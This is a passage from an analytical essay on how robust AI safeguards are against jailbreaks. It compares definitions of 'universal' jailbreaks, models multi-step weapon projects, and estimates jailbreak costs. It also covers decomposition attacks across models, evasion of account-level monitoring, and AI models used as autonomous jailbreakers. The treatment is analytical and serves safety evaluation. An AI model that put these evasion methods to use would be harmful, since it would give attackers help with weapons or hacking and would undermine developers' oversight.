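The argument for this allowance is that withholding what people can freely get elsewhere protects nobody. If an open-weight model already gives the amateur a 25% chance of success, and Heron would give him the same, blocking him saves no victims, while the stricter classifier still burdens honest users. Sørensen cites SpliceCraft, a program for designing DNA that can no longer use a leading model because of limits on biological work. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model that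 only copies cheap and accessible abilities adds very little risk. But it warns that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, partly because people can modify an open-weight model afterwards, and it recommends setting triggers for new evaluations.

The reply is convincing for open-weight models that attackers would actually use. As Kapoor and colleagues note, nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are public, so Heron's safeguards can't stop attackers from getting help from those models. The reply is much less convincing for a rival's closed model, because the rival could repair its safeguards at any time. It also fails for casual users, who may never look for an alternative. The developer of the most capable model has few alternatives to cite, since no other model can do everything that its model can.

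Developers could show the gradual rise by reporting uplift over both the best alternative available today and a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, which Hong and colleagues' comparison group had. The last of the ten developers in the example would report 2 points and 20 points. A developer can use the smaller figure to see how much its own safeguards can achieve, and a government can use the larger one to see how much all the models together have added, which no developer can reduce by itself.

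If Heron's maker relaxes a safeguard because the uplift is low, it should record which alternative it compared Heron with and when. If the alternative was an open-weight model, the decision remains valid as long as Heron is no better at the task. But if the maker relied on a rival's weak safeguards, it should review the decision as soon as the rival fixes them.

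## Whether narrow jailbreaks count or only universal ones

The uplift figures so far are for a jailbroken Heron that helps with whatever the attacker asks, but most jailbreaks unlock much less. Developers tend to promise that universal jailbreaks will be hard to find and to concede that people will find narrow ones. Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak when it released Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. OpenAI had AISI look for universal jailbreaks in its biosecurity safeguards. The value of such a promise depends on the harm and on what the developer means by "universal".

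### Why developers concede narrow jailbreaks

People can word a harmful question in many ways, and a classifier has to distinguish legitimate chemistry questions from ones meant to cause harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, yet red-teamers still got some forbidden answers out of it. A developer that promised to stop every narrow jailbreak would have to refuse even more legitimate users, and would probably break the promise anyway.

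Developers also argue that narrow jailbreaks matter less. Sharma and colleagues give three conditions that a model must meet before it helps a non-expert much with a weapon. Its answers must be reliably accurate, because a novice can't check them. It must help with the vast majority of the novice's questions, and its answers must be detailed and specific. A model under a universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, but under a narrow one it fails at least the second. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies similarly distinguishes jailbreaks that support a harmful process over many interactions from a single toxic output.

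### Three definitions of "universal"

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produces detailed harmful information. For their test, they wrote ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak had to get answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail the model typically gave without safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, describes a later public contest with eight questions on chemical weapons.

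*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on over 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains. Each domain has 72 requests, so the jailbreak has to work on more than 54 of them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls a jailbreak universal if it works "across a range of malicious requests", but doesn't specify how many. It says that the universal jailbreaks AISI has found produce answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The missing number doesn't matter when a jailbreak works on every request tested. In AISI's test of GPT-5.5, one jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

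| Who uses it | Questions | How many the jailbreak must unlock | How good the answers must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, 2025 red-teaming** | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | All ten | At least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| **Anthropic, 2025 public contest** | Eight, on chemical weapons | All eight | Enough detail in common with an unguarded model's answer |
| **FAR.AI, 2026** | 72 in each of five domains | Over 75% in one domain | Specific and relevant, but nobody checks accuracy |
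| **AISI** | Varies | "A range" | Accuracy close to an unguarded model's |

A jailbreak that got Heron to answer 80% of questions about biological weapons would be universal by FAR.AI's rule. If Anthropic drew eight questions at random from the same field, it would unlock all eight only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so it would usually count as narrow.

Conversely, a jailbreak could win Anthropic's contest and still fail on many of FAR.AI's chemical requests. Half of those requests are spread evenly over six topics, including corrosive substances and environmental contamination. A jailbreak that got a model to answer every question about making and spreading nerve agents could win the contest. But if it failed on the other four topics, it would miss 24 of the 72 requests, and its success rate could not exceed 67%.

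Anthropic's results show how much the cut-off matters. Of the 113 jailbreak reports that Sharma and colleagues received, none unlocked all ten questions, but nine unlocked at least seven at the half-detail standard, and any of those that reached eight would have passed a 75% rule. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report unlocked more than five.

A statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak needs to include a definition of the term. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says of a newer system that there was "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, thank AISI and FAR.AI, among others, for red-teaming versions of that system. Both organisations define the term more loosely in their own reports than Anthropic did in its 2025 tests, so a reader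 could easily misjudge what the testers failed to find.

FAR.AI's method also can't rule out narrow jailbreaks. To save money, Timm and colleagues first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it failed on more than half of them. They would usually have dropped a jailbreak that always worked, but only on one topic in six.

### The argument from long projects

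The best case for caring mainly about universal jailbreaks is that serious weapons take many steps. Suppose a novice needs Heron's help at eight steps, and failing at any one of them ends the project. If he must find a separate narrow jailbreak for each step, and each search has a 50% chance of success, his chance of getting all eight answers is:

> 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%

Now give him a universal jailbreak that works on 75% of attempts, and let him try three times at each step. He fails at a step only if all three attempts fail, so his chance of getting all eight answers is:

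> (1 − 0.25³)⁸ ≈ 88%

That comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the attacker gets three tries with the universal jailbreak but only one search for each narrow one. With three searches per step, his chance of success with narrow jailbreaks rises from 0.4% to 34%.

But retrying a known jailbreak may take a minute, while finding a new one may take days. If he never gives up, he needs two searches per step on average, and at two days per search the whole project takes an average of 32 days. That is longer than the four weeks the scale above allows a persistent amateur, and it gives Heron's maker a month to notice him. The lack of a universal jailbreak may therefore delay a patient attacker without stopping him.

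Sharma and colleagues made a similar calculation for their prototype. They assumed that a non-expert has a 95% chance of completing a step with full help and 50% with partial help. Based on their best red-teamer's results, they also assumed that an attacker would get full help at 60% of steps and partial help at the rest. For a 50-step project, they calculated that the safeguards cut the attacker's chance of success by about five orders of magnitude. Under the same assumptions, the chance of completing an eight-step project falls only from 66% to 12%. The argument is much stronger for very long projects than for moderately long ones.

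### When the steps are not independent

These calculations assume that the outcome of one step or attempt doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. But someone who finds one narrow jailbreak has probably learned something about finding another. If the first search has a 50% chance of success and each later one has a 90% chance, a single search per step yields all eight answers 24% of the time, compared with 0.4% if every search had a 50% chance. If what the attacker learned worked at every step, it would be a universal jailbreak.

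Dependence can also hurt the attacker. A universal jailbreak may fail three times on the same question for the same reason, so retrying doesn't help. In the extreme case, it always works on three quarters of the questions and never on the rest. The chance that it works on all eight of the novice's questions is then 0.75⁸, or about 10%. A jailbreak that barely passes FAR.AI's test could be like this, because the test measures the share of requests unlocked. The novice would then need narrow jailbreaks for two of the eight questions on average.

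Some questions are also harder to unlock than others. In Sharma and colleagues' test, at the half-detail standard, only four reports unlocked the most resistant question, while more than thirty unlocked the easiest. If the most resistant question covers an essential step, protecting that step alone could stop the project. The percentage of questions unlocked doesn't show this, since a jailbreak could unlock nine tenths of them and miss the only one whose answer isn't in a textbook. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered.

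Attackers can sometimes get answers to a whole set of questions without a universal jailbreak. In Anthropic's public contest, four of 339 entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one entrant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline, partly because the second needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two entrants had no universal jailbreak. The safeguards therefore failed once or perhaps twice if only universal jailbreaks count, but four times if what matters is whether attackers get the answers.

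The contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough. Without it, a novice could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the contest, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses.

### Harms that need only one answer

If one answer is enough to do the damage, the argument from long projects mostly disappears:

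| What the attacker has | Chance of getting eight answers | Chance of getting one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreaks, one search per step | 0.4% | 50% |
| Narrow jailbreaks, three searches per step | 34% | 88% |
| Universal jailbreak, three independent tries per step | 88% | 98% |
| Universal jailbreak that always fails on the same quarter of questions | 10% | 75% |

A serious flaw in widely used software is the obvious example. According to Anthropic, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report preceded the model's suspension in June 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic described the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". That description may be accurate, but owners of vulnerable software can't judge from it how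 much danger they are in.

A narrow jailbreak unlocks few kinds of request, but an attacker may be able to use it many times. Suppose a jailbreak makes Heron look for flaws in any program it is given, but does nothing else. If Heron finds a serious flaw in one program out of a hundred, an attacker who submits a thousand programs can expect to find ten such flaws. Similarly, a scammer who needs only persuasive letters can send the same kind of request all year.

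A defender of the universal standard could reply that a hacker who has found a flaw still has to write a working exploit, get into a network and avoid detection, and may need the model's help with each of these. That reply is fair for an amateur, whose chance of getting all the help he needs is about 6% if there are four such steps and he makes one search for each. A professional can do most of the work himself and may want the model only to find the flaw.

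Likewise, the novice seeking a biological weapon needs help at all eight steps, but a trained team might be stuck at only one. A single search for a narrow jailbreak then gives the team a 50% chance of getting the missing answer. Sharma and colleagues' conditions are explicitly about non-experts, so they don't justify ignoring narrow jailbreaks in a claim that also covers specialists. In the invented weapon case, where ten experts accounted for nearly all the expected deaths, a developer that looked only for universal jailbreaks would protect against the less dangerous group.

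### Harmless-looking pieces that add up

Attackers can also get help without jailbreaking any model. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jones and colleagues showed that people can misuse a combination of models even when each is safe by itself. A capable model with good safeguards answers questions that look innocent, and a weaker model with poor safeguards does the part that the capable one would refuse, so testing either model alone would miss the danger.

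Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much it helps an attacker to spread a question over several harmless-looking requests. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that were too hard for weak models and that well-protected models refused to answer. When asked directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and got 1.3% right. The most successful ordinary jailbreak they tried raised this to 18.7%. When they split up each question and had a weak model combine the replies, the score was 50.6%. The weak model alone did little better than guessing.

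Splitting up the questions made much less difference against models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 77.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly and 81.2% when the researchers split them up. An attacker has little reason to disguise a request that the model would grant anyway, so splitting is most useful against models whose developers have worked hardest on refusals.

With a score of 50.6%, this attack would not count as a universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's rule. It may not be a jailbreak at all, since the capable model only answers requests that its developer is willing to let it answer. Heron's maker could truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak even while attackers used this method to get half of what they wanted. Anthropic caught the missile engineers in Yemen and the Iranian malware developer splitting up their work, which suggests that real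 attackers already rely on this method.

These pieces are also harder to detect. Brown and colleagues trained a classifier on examples of each kind of attack. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 at recognising jailbreaks but only 0.76 at recognising the pieces of a split-up task. When they used a larger model and gave it a user's most suspicious requests together, its score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Grouping requests this way requires the provider to know that they come from the same person, so an attacker could make it less effective by using several accounts.

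The benchmark is a multiple-choice biology quiz, which is much easier than planning a weapon. The researchers counted an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, without having experts check it. They also found that splitting lowered scores on harmless questions that the model would have answered directly, probably because some information is lost in the process, and more might be lost in a long project.

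### Which standard fits which harm

Resistance to universal jailbreaks is a reasonable standard when the attackers are novices who need help throughout a long project, such as making a biological weapon from scratch. The test questions should follow the steps of that project, including the hardest steps, and the developer should count anyone who gets all the answers, even with a different jailbreak for each. Otherwise, the result would omit entrants like the two in Anthropic's contest who got every answer without a universal jailbreak.

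When the attacker is a trained biologist, a narrow jailbreak should count if it provides help with a step that few specialists can do. A developer could list those steps and test each one. It wouldn't have to defend every question in biology to the same standard, so its safeguards could avoid getting in the way of most honest researchers.

Narrow jailbreaks should also count in hacking when they unlock something that does damage by itself or that an attacker can repeat against many targets, such as finding serious flaws. A jailbreak that only gets Heron to explain an old, well-known virus matters far less, however reliably it works. For scam letters, one narrow jailbreak is all a criminal needs, but the harm from each success is small enough that a developer may prefer to tolerate some jailbreaks and ban the people who use them heavily.

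Neither standard fits attackers who spread their work over many innocent-looking requests. To assess robustness against them, a developer would have to measure how much of a harmful project testers can finish by any method, including with help from other companies' models, and how far they get before the developer's monitoring catches them.

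## What a jailbreak costs and how far that protects

Whether an attacker uses one universal jailbreak or several narrow ones, he has to put in hours of work, spend money on queries, lose accounts to bans and risk getting caught. Developers who accept that no model is jailbreak-proof try to make jailbreaking too slow, expensive and risky for most attackers, so their protection is a matter of degree. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to get past stops people who would give up sooner, and one that takes a month stops many more.

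The costs are hard to add up because attackers value them differently. Suppose an expert spends seven hours jailbreaking Heron, pays $60 for queries and loses four accounts that cost $25 each to replace. If she could earn $100 an hour in another job, the jailbreak costs her $860. A student who does it for fun would count only the $160. Neither total includes the risk of detection, which might mean a closed account for one person and a prison sentence for another. Failed searches add to the cost too. If each search costs the expert $860 and only one in four succeeds, she should expect each jailbreak to cost $3,440.

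### Ten minutes against seven hours

The clearest evidence that developers can make jailbreaking harder comes from AISI, which in December 2025 compared two unnamed leading models that had come out six months apart. An expert red-teamer looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer questions about biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the older model, which still had a publicly known weakness, and over seven hours on the newer one, which required a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so getting the same result from the newer model took about 40 times as much expert effort.

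The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The arithmetic is right, but the two times cover different work. The seven hours include finding the jailbreak, while the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding the public weakness. If that person had needed three hours, the time needed for discovery would have little more than doubled. For a persistent amateur, who can copy jailbreaks but not invent them, the change may have been much greater than 40-fold, since the newer model apparently had no public jailbreak to copy.

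The ratio is also based on only one timing per model. If the first test had taken twenty minutes, the increase would have been about 21-fold. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that the answers might be wrong, or too difficult for a novice to use.

Protection is weaker for most models and most kinds of harm. In his talk, Davies of AISI put the time for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort a company puts into them.

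Later timings concern hacking, so they don't extend the biology comparison. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that also worked on tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Citing OpenAI's account of its safety tests, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. No post title on AISI's red-team list, which runs to 23 November 2026, indicates a newer comparison like the one from 2025.

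OpenAI measures its progress in refusals instead of hours. On its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were an independent attempt, an attacker would need an average of about 12 attempts to get an answer from Astra and 2.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol. A real attacker would probably need fewer by repeating whatever worked. A fixed set of tests is also a poor measure of how hard it is to find a jailbreak that isn't in it.

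### FAR.AI's prices

Timm and colleagues estimated what a jailbreak costs in dollars for the four models in FAR.AI's comparison. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July. The tests covered five domains, which were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They started with 67 jailbreak building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. One experienced red-teamer chose all 500 expert-guided combinations.

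| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

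The counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert tried half as many combinations. Per combination tried, expert guidance succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert also had to spread the combinations evenly over 23 types of attack and didn't tailor them to any model, so an expert without these constraints might do better still. Both searches succeeded most in the same domains, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

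Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages leave out wages, the work of building the toolkit and the cost of replacing banned accounts. At $100 an hour, 35 minutes of an expert's time would cost as much as the average jailbreak of Grok 4.5.

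*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that the figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's toolkit and aren't market prices. The technical report doesn't support its claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". Most jailbreaks from the random search were universal in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

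An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, not 63. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find the first one in each domain:

> cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

They assume an attacker who screens each candidate jailbreak with their own short test of eight requests, then tries those that pass on the rest of the 103 requests. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and one in 50 is universal. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. The attacker needs 50 candidates on average to find a universal one, which costs about $44. Trying every candidate on all 103 requests would cost about $258.

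The correction raises the estimate when the successful candidates are variations on one idea. A correction factor of 2 would raise the $44 to about $88. Raising the estimate for this reason is questionable, because someone who draws candidates at random finds a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones are similar. Their similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block ten variations with one fix.

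By this formula, leaving out biology, a universal jailbreak costs from $102 (chemical) to $206 (cyber) for Grok 4.5 and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of method can reverse how the domains rank by cost. Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards are its weakest by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but by the formula they are the most expensive to break of the four that FAR.AI broke. The ranking of the models is more stable. Changing how the attacker screens candidates moved Grok 4.5's median cost between $120 and $925, but it was always the cheapest model to break.

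### When a search finds nothing

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they give a lower bound on the cost instead of an average. They are 95% confident that if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker who searched as they did would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it. The bound uses the "rule of three", under which the true success rate is probably below 3/*n* if *n* random trials produce no successes. After 1,000 failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so a pool of 100 million combinations could contain as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

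The expert's results make a success rate of 0.3% in the random search unlikely. If expert guidance had helped as much as it did on the two weaker models, that rate would have led to between 18 and 39 successes among the expert's 500 combinations. There were none, but a much smaller number of combinations could still work.

The search also excluded adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues say these attacks cost much more to run but can be particularly effective against the best-protected models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. AISI's reported results on GPT-5.6 show that the bound may be far above an expert's real costs. At $100 an hour, a jailbreak that takes an expert one eight-hour day costs $800, a small fraction of $14,200. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI blocked the jailbreaks AISI had reported and FAR.AI's bound applies only to its own search method.

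Automation can make the price of a single run even less informative. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, its automated attack cost about $330 to run against Anthropic's classifiers and $210 against OpenAI's, but it took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

Grading errors may also have hidden some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the automatic graders had missed about 24% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If the graders missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, even one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be that uniform, since the same testing found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks, especially as the newer model did no better than the old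 one in the other four domains.

### From hours to expected harm

A developer that knows a jailbreak takes seven hours still has to decide whether that is long enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends connecting such results to a risk threshold, and the "uplift model" in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is one way to do this.

The calculation starts with curves that plot the requests red-teamers got fulfilled against the hours they spent, including the time added for bans. To set that added time, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use. If a red-teamer needs seven hours and would have lost three accounts, each taking five hours to replace, the jailbreak counts as taking 22 hours.

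The developer combines the curves into an estimate, *E*(*r*), of the time an attacker needs to get *r* requests past the safeguards. Experts then estimate *S*₁(*t*), the chance that a novice succeeds after working for a time *t* with the unguarded model. If he makes *Q* requests per day, *r* requests take him *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, he reaches the same point *E*(*r*) later:

> *S*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *S*₁(*r*/*Q*)

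Here *S*₂ is his chance of success with the guarded model. The experts also estimate *S*₀, his chance without the assistant, along with how long novices are prepared to keep going, the number of attempts per year (*a*) and the damage from each success (*D*). The developer averages *S*₀ and *S*₂ over the times that novices are prepared to spend:

> added harm per year = *a* × *D* × (average *S*₂ − average *S*₀)

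(The paper's equation for the risk without the assistant contains *S*₁ where it should have *S*₀, apparently a misprint.)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose novices make 20 attempts a year at an attack that would kill 1,000 people. Each week of work adds 0.05 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without Heron and 0.1 points with an unguarded Heron. If Heron has safeguards, the novice first loses two weeks finding a universal jailbreak.

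| Time the novice spends | Share of attempts | Chance without Heron | Chance with unguarded Heron | Chance with guarded Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 50% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 24 weeks | 20% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| **Average** | | **0.52%** | **1.04%** | **0.84%** |
| **Expected deaths in a year** | | **104** | **208** | **168** |

Without safeguards, Heron adds 104 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards reduce this to 64. They remove all the uplift for people who stop after four weeks, but only a sixth of it for people who work for 24 weeks. If the developer's threshold were 50 added deaths a year, these safeguards would not meet it, and the developer would have to make jailbreaks take longer or restrict access to the model.

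Clymer and colleagues admit that some of the model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose estimates that overstate the risk. For example, the model assumes that a novice asks the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards. A real attacker would probably look up the easy answers in a textbook and use jailbreaks only for the rest, so safeguards would delay him less than the model predicts. The model also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if attackers share jailbreaks.

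A long project also gives the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which the safeguards suddenly failed completely. With their example values, the risk took three months to pass the threshold because attackers still had most of their work to do, so a developer that restricted access within a month would act in time. They leave open how to handle attacks that take only a few days or a few requests. AISI sees a similar benefit for society, since strong safeguards on the most capable models delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, which gives governments time to prepare.

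### When a jailbreak saves more time than it takes

In clear cases, a developer may not need the full calculation. Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts could compare the time an attacker spends on jailbreaking with the time the answers save him. Suppose Heron's answers to eight requests would save an attacker 40 hours. If one universal jailbreak takes seven hours and works on all eight requests, he saves 33 hours. If he needs a new seven-hour jailbreak for each request, he spends 56 hours to save 40 and would do better without Heron.

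Many cases fall in between, because a jailbreak may work for a while before the developer blocks it:

| Requests answered before the jailbreak stops working | Jailbreaks needed | Hours spent | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 33 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 | 56 | −16 |

A developer that blocks jailbreaks quickly can protect people even if each new jailbreak is no harder to find than the last. Knowing that an expert needed seven hours isn't enough to tell whether an attacker would gain 33 hours or lose 16.

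The last row assumes that the attacker wants all eight answers from Heron. If one answer saves him 20 hours and the other seven save 20 hours in total, he can jailbreak Heron for the first answer only and work out the rest himself. The jailbreak takes seven hours, so he saves 13 hours overall.

The comparison also treats everyone's hours as equal. If a novice needed ten times as long as the expert, a universal jailbreak would take him 70 hours, more than it would save him. But a novice might never have worked out one of the answers by himself. The time saved is then a poor measure of what the answer is worth to him, and he might spend hundreds of hours to get it.

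Bad answers would also reduce the 40 hours, since the attacker would lose time on mistakes. Developers may not be able to rely on this for long. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable.

### Hobbyists and patient groups

Suppose a hobbyist is willing to spend ten hours on Heron. A seven-hour jailbreak takes 70% of that time and leaves him three hours to use it. Five people working full time for 30 weeks have 6,000 hours, and seven hours is about 0.1% of that. The jailbreak may not even delay their project, because one member can look for it while the others continue the other work.

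Suppose again that half of the would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. If a scam letter takes ten minutes with an unguarded model, a seven-hour jailbreak makes it take 43 times as long, so about one scammer in 43 would persist. But a scammer who planned to write a thousand letters could spread the seven hours over all of them, which would add only about 25 seconds to each. A weapons project might need 400 hours without Heron, 360 with an unguarded Heron, and 367 with a guarded Heron that has to be jailbroken first. On the same assumption, 11% more people would be willing to see the project through with an unguarded Heron than without Heron, and 9% more would still be willing with the guarded one.

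The financial cost of a jailbreak is also a bigger obstacle for a novice than for a criminal group. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 is almost half of a novice's maximum budget in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but less than 2% of a criminal group's budget of $1 million. Bans also hurt a hobbyist who has only one account, in his own name, more than a group that can set up dozens in advance. OpenAI says it treats accounts more conservatively if it considers them higher risk, but this hinders an attacker only until he switches to an account that looks harmless.

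The risk of detection may deter the group more. A hobbyist who gets caught might lose only his account, but the group could lose months of work and its members could go to prison. If each day of jailbreaking carries a 2% chance of an investigation that ends the project, a group that spends 50 days on it has a 64% chance of being stopped. Detection deters the group only if the provider reports what it sees to someone who can act on it. A state-backed team working from its own country has little to fear from the police.

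## Jailbreaks that are shared, sold or found by AI

The person who finds a jailbreak pays most of its cost, and the people who get it from her pay very little. Suppose an expert spends 100 hours on a jailbreak for Heron, and 1,000 people use it:

> 100 hours × 60 minutes / 1,000 people = 6 minutes each

A casual user willing to spend six minutes can use a jailbreak that took an expert 100 hours, because he only has to find it and paste it in. This is the best argument against safeguards that stop only casual users. Experts will get past them, and a universal jailbreak, which Davies calls "a recipe you can use" to get harmful answers consistently, lets casual users do the same.

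The argument assumes that the jailbreak reaches many people and still works when they try it.

### How jailbreaks spread

The simplest way to share a jailbreak is to post it publicly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X, as Pliny the Liberator did with his screenshots of Fable 5. A post can reach thousands of people within hours, but its view count doesn't show how many readers tried the jailbreak or wanted to hurt anyone.

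Organisations can also teach jailbreaking to their members. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members to jailbreak AI models so that they can fix weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figures for how many people the group has trained or how often the techniques work. The report fits the argument about sharing, because one skilled member can teach many others who would never have found a jailbreak themselves.

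Sellers can also save customers from having to learn a jailbreak. Abliteration.ai's *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway* advertises access to models that don't refuse, one of them based on the open-weight GLM-5.3. The company markets the service to security testers, researchers and defence contractors, among others, and by default keeps no record of what they ask. The service doesn't refute any claim about Heron, because it doesn't jailbreak a protected model. But it lets customers use an open-weight model without safeguards even if they don't have a powerful computer or know how to remove the safeguards themselves, which makes such models a realistic alternative for many more amateurs.

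A jailbreak of a closed model could be worth more to a buyer than a jailbreak of an open one, because the best closed models are more capable. Anthropic has warned that someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat the warning but don't give an example of such a sale. In a related case, the developer of the platform that gave virologists access to Claude dealt with refusals on his users' behalf, though he did so by switching to another company's model.

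Testers could leak jailbreaks too, since they often have working ones before the developer has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that dissatisfied researchers may publish their findings to get attention, retaliate or force a quick fix. Their example is from ordinary software: an independent researcher published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. The risk grows with the number of people who know the jailbreak. If 200 testers know it and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it before the fix, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A developer that invites more testers will probably find more weaknesses, but it also has to fix them faster.

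### One jailbreak for several models

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is useful to more people and harder to stop. Tangermann, in *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy*, cites a report by the security firm HiddenLayer that one technique worked on nearly every major model of the time, including Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. If one developer takes two days to block such a technique and another takes thirty, attackers can use it for thirty days, but only on the slower developer's model after the second day.

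In July 2026, Pliny claimed to have a technique that works on all the leading models, but this is unconfirmed. In June, Anthropic had disputed his claim about Fable 5, as SecurityWeek reported. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* doesn't show whether the July claim is true, since his technique may not be among the combinations FAR.AI tried. To confirm the claim, independent testers would have to reproduce the technique on each model and have specialists check the answers.

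### AI systems as jailbreakers

A user may not need a human expert if an AI system can look for jailbreaks for him. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) told four AI models to jailbreak nine others, then gave them no further guidance. The attackers tried to get answers to 70 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, poisons and explosives. Three more AI models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a reply as a success only if it scored 5, which required instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

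The headline success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a fully harmful answer. Most of the targets' replies were not fully harmful. Even in cybercrime, the category where attackers did best, only 7.89% got the top score.

The results varied widely between targets. The last column below shows the chance that an attacker who needs eight answers would get them all, if every request had the same separate chance of success:

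| Target | Requests fully answered for at least one AI attacker | Chance of getting eight answers |
|---|---|---|
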